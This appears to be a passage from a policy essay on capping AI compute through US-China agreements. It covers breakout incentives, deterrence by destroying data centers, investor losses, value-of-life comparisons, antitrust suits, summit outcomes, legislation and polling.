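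If the two are also equal in capability, either one moves ahead as soon as it breaks out, so the agreement can hold only if a small lead isn't decisive. With compute still growing and monitoring at its original cost, the agreement could last until month 12.4 if building a decisive lead takes a year of full-speed progress, but it could never start if six months is enough.

Offering China a larger share of the world's chips to win its consent would make the agreement harder to start. A follower that learns nothing from the leader must be at least 4.9 months behind for the agreement to start if it has a quarter of the leader's compute, and at least 7.3 months behind if it has half. Plan A would bring China past half the American total by 2040, and its open research would also narrow the capability gap. A more equal division therefore needs cheaper or faster monitoring from the first day, and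 could reasonably wait until both sides have tested the monitoring technology.

### What happens after a violation

Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and escalate if necessary to disrupting the offender's AI development. Sanctions often take years to work, far longer than any of the windows above. In Gan's model, the victim responds by resuming its own research. This is quick, and a government would usually want to do it, but it restarts the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

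Plan A relies on a much harsher threat. As Forethought describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If one side cheated, the other would stop the messages and destroy the data centers. Kokotajlo says the aim is to return both sides to roughly where they stood before the deal, so that neither can race with the computing power built up under it.

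Davidson doubts that an attack would stop a cheater. An intelligence explosion might take only days by then, so a delay of days in detecting or destroying anything could be fatal. The cheater could also copy its models elsewhere before the attack.

Davidson's greatest concern is that the victim of cheating would choose not to attack. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation, but under Plan A the same fear would protect the cheater. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centers and lose its own, or it could join the race and keep them. To prevent quick rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Chinese leaders would attack only if they were still convinced that a fast intelligence explosion was an unacceptable danger, possibly years after the leaders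 who signed the deal had left office.

Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval. This would make the threat more credible but a false alarm far more dangerous. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, already worries that data centers built to be vulnerable would invite attack in a crisis, because each side might fear losing its chance to strike first. The critique *AI 2040* adds that either country could use its power to destroy the data centers for unrelated reasons. If China's economy depended less on AI chips, for example, it might gain from destroying everyone's.

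These problems are smaller under an early freeze on hardware, because there would be less to destroy and a breakout would probably take months rather than days. The victim could then start with inspections and sanctions and resume its own research if they failed.

Even good verification can't keep a government in an agreement it no longer wants. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for most of three decades. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the last limits expired in 2026. The United States withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran after about two years, although IAEA inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying.

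## What a cap would cost and who supports one

Governments keep agreements they think are worthwhile, and a cap could cost investors a lot of money. But Albert Wenger, the venture capitalist who proposed a limit, measured in gigawatts, on new data centers, thinks AI companies would benefit overall.

### Whether AI companies would gain from a joint slowdown

On his blog Continuations, Wenger calls a slowdown "economically good for every AI player." He argues that businesses are years away from making full use of current models, so each further improvement earns less while requiring more capital spending. If all the AI companies slowed down together, revenue could catch up with capability while spending fell.

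The arithmetic partly supports him. At the top of Niall Ferguson's range, companies spend $1.8 trillion a year and need about $2.3 trillion of revenue in the fifth year. If a cap held spending at $740 billion a year, they would need about $960 billion by the same formula. If AI revenue started at roughly $160 billion and doubled every year, it would reach $960 billion in a little over two and a half years and $2.3 trillion in almost four.

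But revenue might also grow more slowly under a cap. Anthropic has more than twelve times as many large customers as a year ago, but its models improved a lot in that time, and nobody knows how many of those customers the old models would have attracted. Competitors could also catch up with leading companies that had to stop improving their models, and undercut their prices. Unlike a cap on training runs alone, a cap on chips would soften this effect, because scarce computing power would keep prices up.

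Chipmakers would almost certainly lose sales, because they depend on the stock of chips growing. Suppose the world's stock rises from 20 million to 50 million H100-equivalents in a year, and governments then freeze it at 50 million. Chipmakers sold 30 million that year. If chips last five years, replacements would average only 10 million a year, so sales would fall by two-thirds.

Wenger accepts that a slowdown would probably cause a stock market correction. He prefers a managed correction now to an unmanaged one later, when companies will have borrowed much more. Wenger is a technology investor, so a correction could cost him money too. If a managed correction costs $10 trillion and a later crash would cost $30 trillion, acting now is cheaper on average only if the chance of that crash is above one in three. Central banks' warnings make a crash plausible, but fast revenue growth could prevent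 it. Governments could set the limit, but they would have much less control over how far share prices fell on the day they announced it.

### What investors would lose

The most detailed estimate comes from Peter McCluskey, an investor who wanted to know what a pause would do to his own portfolio. Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026) models a two-year pause beginning in 2028. In this scenario, an international agency enforces the pause, companies cut spending on training by 90%, and AI progress slows to a fifth of its usual speed. McCluskey expects the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, to fall by 27.8% at first and still be down 17.6% a year later.

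| Sector | Value before the pause | Immediate change | Change after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI labs | $3 trillion | −68.9% | −63.9% |
| Semiconductors | $8 trillion | −56.2% | −49.5% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | −43.6% | −34.1% |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | −34.1% | −23.8% |
| All other companies | $35 trillion | −12.0% | −0.6% |

The immediate loss would be about $20 trillion. Companies outside AI would recover almost completely within a year, partly because they would face less competition from AI developers for capital. McCluskey predicts interest rates of about 7% in 2029 with a pause and 11% without regulation. For comparison, the S&P 500 fell by about 25% between January and October 2022, and the United States avoided a recession. A similar fall could do more damage now because AI companies have borrowed far more since then.

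The length of the pause hardly matters in this model, where the index falls 27.5% for a one-year pause and 29.6% for a four-year one. Investors care more about the years after the pause, when McCluskey assumes regulation still halves the rate of progress. AI revenue in 2040 reaches $200 trillion without a pause but only $26 trillion with one. If the pause only delayed everything by two years, revenue would reach about $101 trillion. A government that wanted to limit the losses would therefore do well to announce early what rules will follow the cap.

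These numbers rest on extreme expectations. Revenue of $200 trillion is far more than the world produces today, and McCluskey assumes economic growth of 30% a year by 2040. He presents that as what investors might believe in 2028, not his own forecast. If investors are less optimistic when a cap begins, they have less to lose. The model also produces an "implied" loss of $840 trillion for the AI sector, more than eleven times the value of all the companies in the table, so its long-run figures deserve little trust.

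A reader of the LessWrong version of *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* objects that it seems to confuse the stock market with the economy. The reader argues that money leaving AI moves to the next most promising industry, and that over time workers do too. The objection is right about the long run, but converting a half-built data center to another use takes much longer than moving an electrician to another project.

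The kind of cap would determine which lenders lose. McCluskey's pause would stop training, which would free chips for other work and lower chip rental prices. That would hurt neoclouds and their lenders. A freeze on installed chips would instead make existing chips scarce, so they would hold their value longer. Lenders to running data centers could gain, while lenders to unfinished ones would lose heavily.

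Companies such as Alphabet and Anthropic have also committed to buildings and chips that a cap might forbid them to use. If a law prohibited a project, courts might release the buyer from its contract, but the supplier would then bear the loss. Governments could let companies finish sites already under construction, which would waste less money but require a higher cap.

### Growth, lives and the risk of catastrophe

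A cap would also delay any benefits of better AI for medicine, science and living standards. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880. If AI can replace human labor, simple growth models predict that economies will grow at least ten times as fast and that AI will eventually account for nearly all growth, so stopping AI would stop most progress.

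The comparison is weaker against a cap that only slows growth in computing power, because people could keep using existing models and improving them. But the post makes a good point that a cap costs more when the economy depends more on AI. Likewise, in McCluskey's model, the S&P 500 falls 22.5% if AI is one important technology among several and 31.8% if it is the main source of growth. An early cap therefore costs less, and it is also more effective.

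Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has estimated how much to spend on AI safety. US regulators generally value a life at $10 million. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, explains that avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US economic output per person. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk, its timing and how well spending reduces it. The best level of spending averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP, about $2.5 trillion a year, or three times what the five largest American spenders plan to invest in 2026.

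McCluskey's figure of $20 trillion is a loss of about $59,000 for each of 340 million Americans. At the value of life Jones uses to estimate spending on safety, that loss would be worth bearing if the cap lowered everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by 0.6 percentage points. The necessary reduction is probably smaller, since foreigners own many of the shares and a fall in share prices is not an equal loss of goods and services.

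In about a third of Jones' simulations, however, the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was negligible or nothing could reduce it. A cap that rivals evade likewise does little to reduce the risk, even if the danger is large.

The lives a delay would save can also be compared with the lives it would lose. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that each year of delay loses 6 million lives. With 8 billion people alive, a one-year delay saves as many lives as it loses if it lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.075 percentage points. Even if AI could prevent every death, a reduction of 0.75 points would be enough. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones found that people should accept considerably more risk from AI if it also lengthens their lives, because they are trading lives for lives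 rather than lives for income.

Some costs are harder to measure in dollars or lives. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, worries most that international limits would concentrate power over AI and unwisely give up ground to authoritarian governments. He still wants governments to "build the brakes" so they can slow down if the evidence of danger gets stronger. This would be much cheaper than a cap. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated, for example, that the first verification equipment would cost under $10 billion, compared with McCluskey's $20 trillion for a cap.

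### Antitrust law and the charge of protecting incumbents

A cap can make the companies it restricts richer. If a freeze raised the rent of an H100-equivalent by $1 an hour, the rental value of Google's 5 million would rise by almost $44 billion a year, and a newcomer would have to pay the higher price. Governments could recover some of this windfall by auctioning permits. The tax on AI chips that Jones suggests to fund safety research would do something similar.

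Critics suspect that the companies want such an advantage. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law so that rivals could hold certain safety discussions. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that request both new regulations and an exemption. He was giving his personal opinion, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). The administration also dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

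On September 18, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They say the companies made an illegal agreement, mostly on September 12, when the leaders of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI publicly backed a call for a slowdown by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. They argue that the agreement would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

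The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies actually agreed with each other, since rivals are allowed to hold the same opinion and say so in public. The plaintiffs don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or even for an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, accepts that AI could "kill us all" but argues that private deals between companies are the wrong way to prevent it. The suit therefore threatens a cap companies arrange among themselves much more than one governments impose by law or treaty.

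Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a formal exemption. The most common answer in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was that guidance from regulators would be enough. For example, a company could describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. One expert said industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that the law lets regulators weigh safety against lost competition, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding that engineers had defended as protecting the public.

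Joint work on security is less controversial than a joint slowdown. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill that would stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on security risks. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in this year's defense bill. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). None of this clearly allows rivals to agree on how many chips each may buy. To a court, such an agreement would look much like an ordinary cartel limiting output.

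### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September, even while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Days later, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026).

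Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hold back innovation.

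The American account is more specific. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him saying that this had "nothing to do with competition". Bessent wants American labs to keep their lead, which he considers the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Xinhua doesn't mention the military agreement, and neither side has explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

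Neither government's account mentions a limit on chips, data centers, electricity or training. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it. They may only have been discussing AI in general, which the Trump administration now calls "super intelligence." The same report says Washington tightened restrictions on chip exports to China just before the meeting.

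Bessent also said that China has ordered few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy under license, because it is trying to build its own. If so, the United States has less to offer, since access to American chips is one of the few things it could trade for China's acceptance of a smaller share.

Still, the rivalry doesn't rule out a cap. Like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, each country may prefer to hold back if it expects the other to. In an example from Carlsmith, extinction is 50% likely if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% likely if the rival does, and 10% likely if both go slowly. An official who keeps insisting that the other side will never slow down can help make that true. The safety channel doesn't limit anything, but it could help each side learn what the other intends.

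### Bills in Congress and public opinion

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalize AI that people already use. Casar has since said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI is a priority for the next Congress. The bill has not become law, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it after the current Congress ends in early January.

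In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also proposed a federal moratorium on new AI data centers, which has not become law either. Both proposals would bind only one side of the race, so neither is a balanced cap. A construction ban would also still let companies replace old chips with better ones or build in other countries.

Polls suggest that many Americans would accept slower progress. When Gallup asked 3,128 adults in spring 2025 which of two goals the government should prioritize, 80% chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% chose developing AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. That fall, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults. In that survey, 64% said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable,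 or that nobody should ever build it, and 5% favored fast, unregulated development.

Americans were more divided about data centers. In an August 2025 survey for the news site Heatmap, 44% of about 3,700 registered voters said they would welcome one near their home, slightly more than the share who would oppose it. Most of the growth in local opposition came after the survey, so support may well be lower now.

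These questions don't measure support for a balanced cap. Gallup mentioned slower development but not a fall in share prices or an agreement with China. Someone who opposes a data center because of noise or electricity bills may not mind one in the next state. McCluskey expects fear of losing jobs to create strong pressure for a pause, and financial losses to create moderate pressure to weaken one. Many voters could feel both pressures, since their jobs may be at risk from AI while their retirement savings depend on it.
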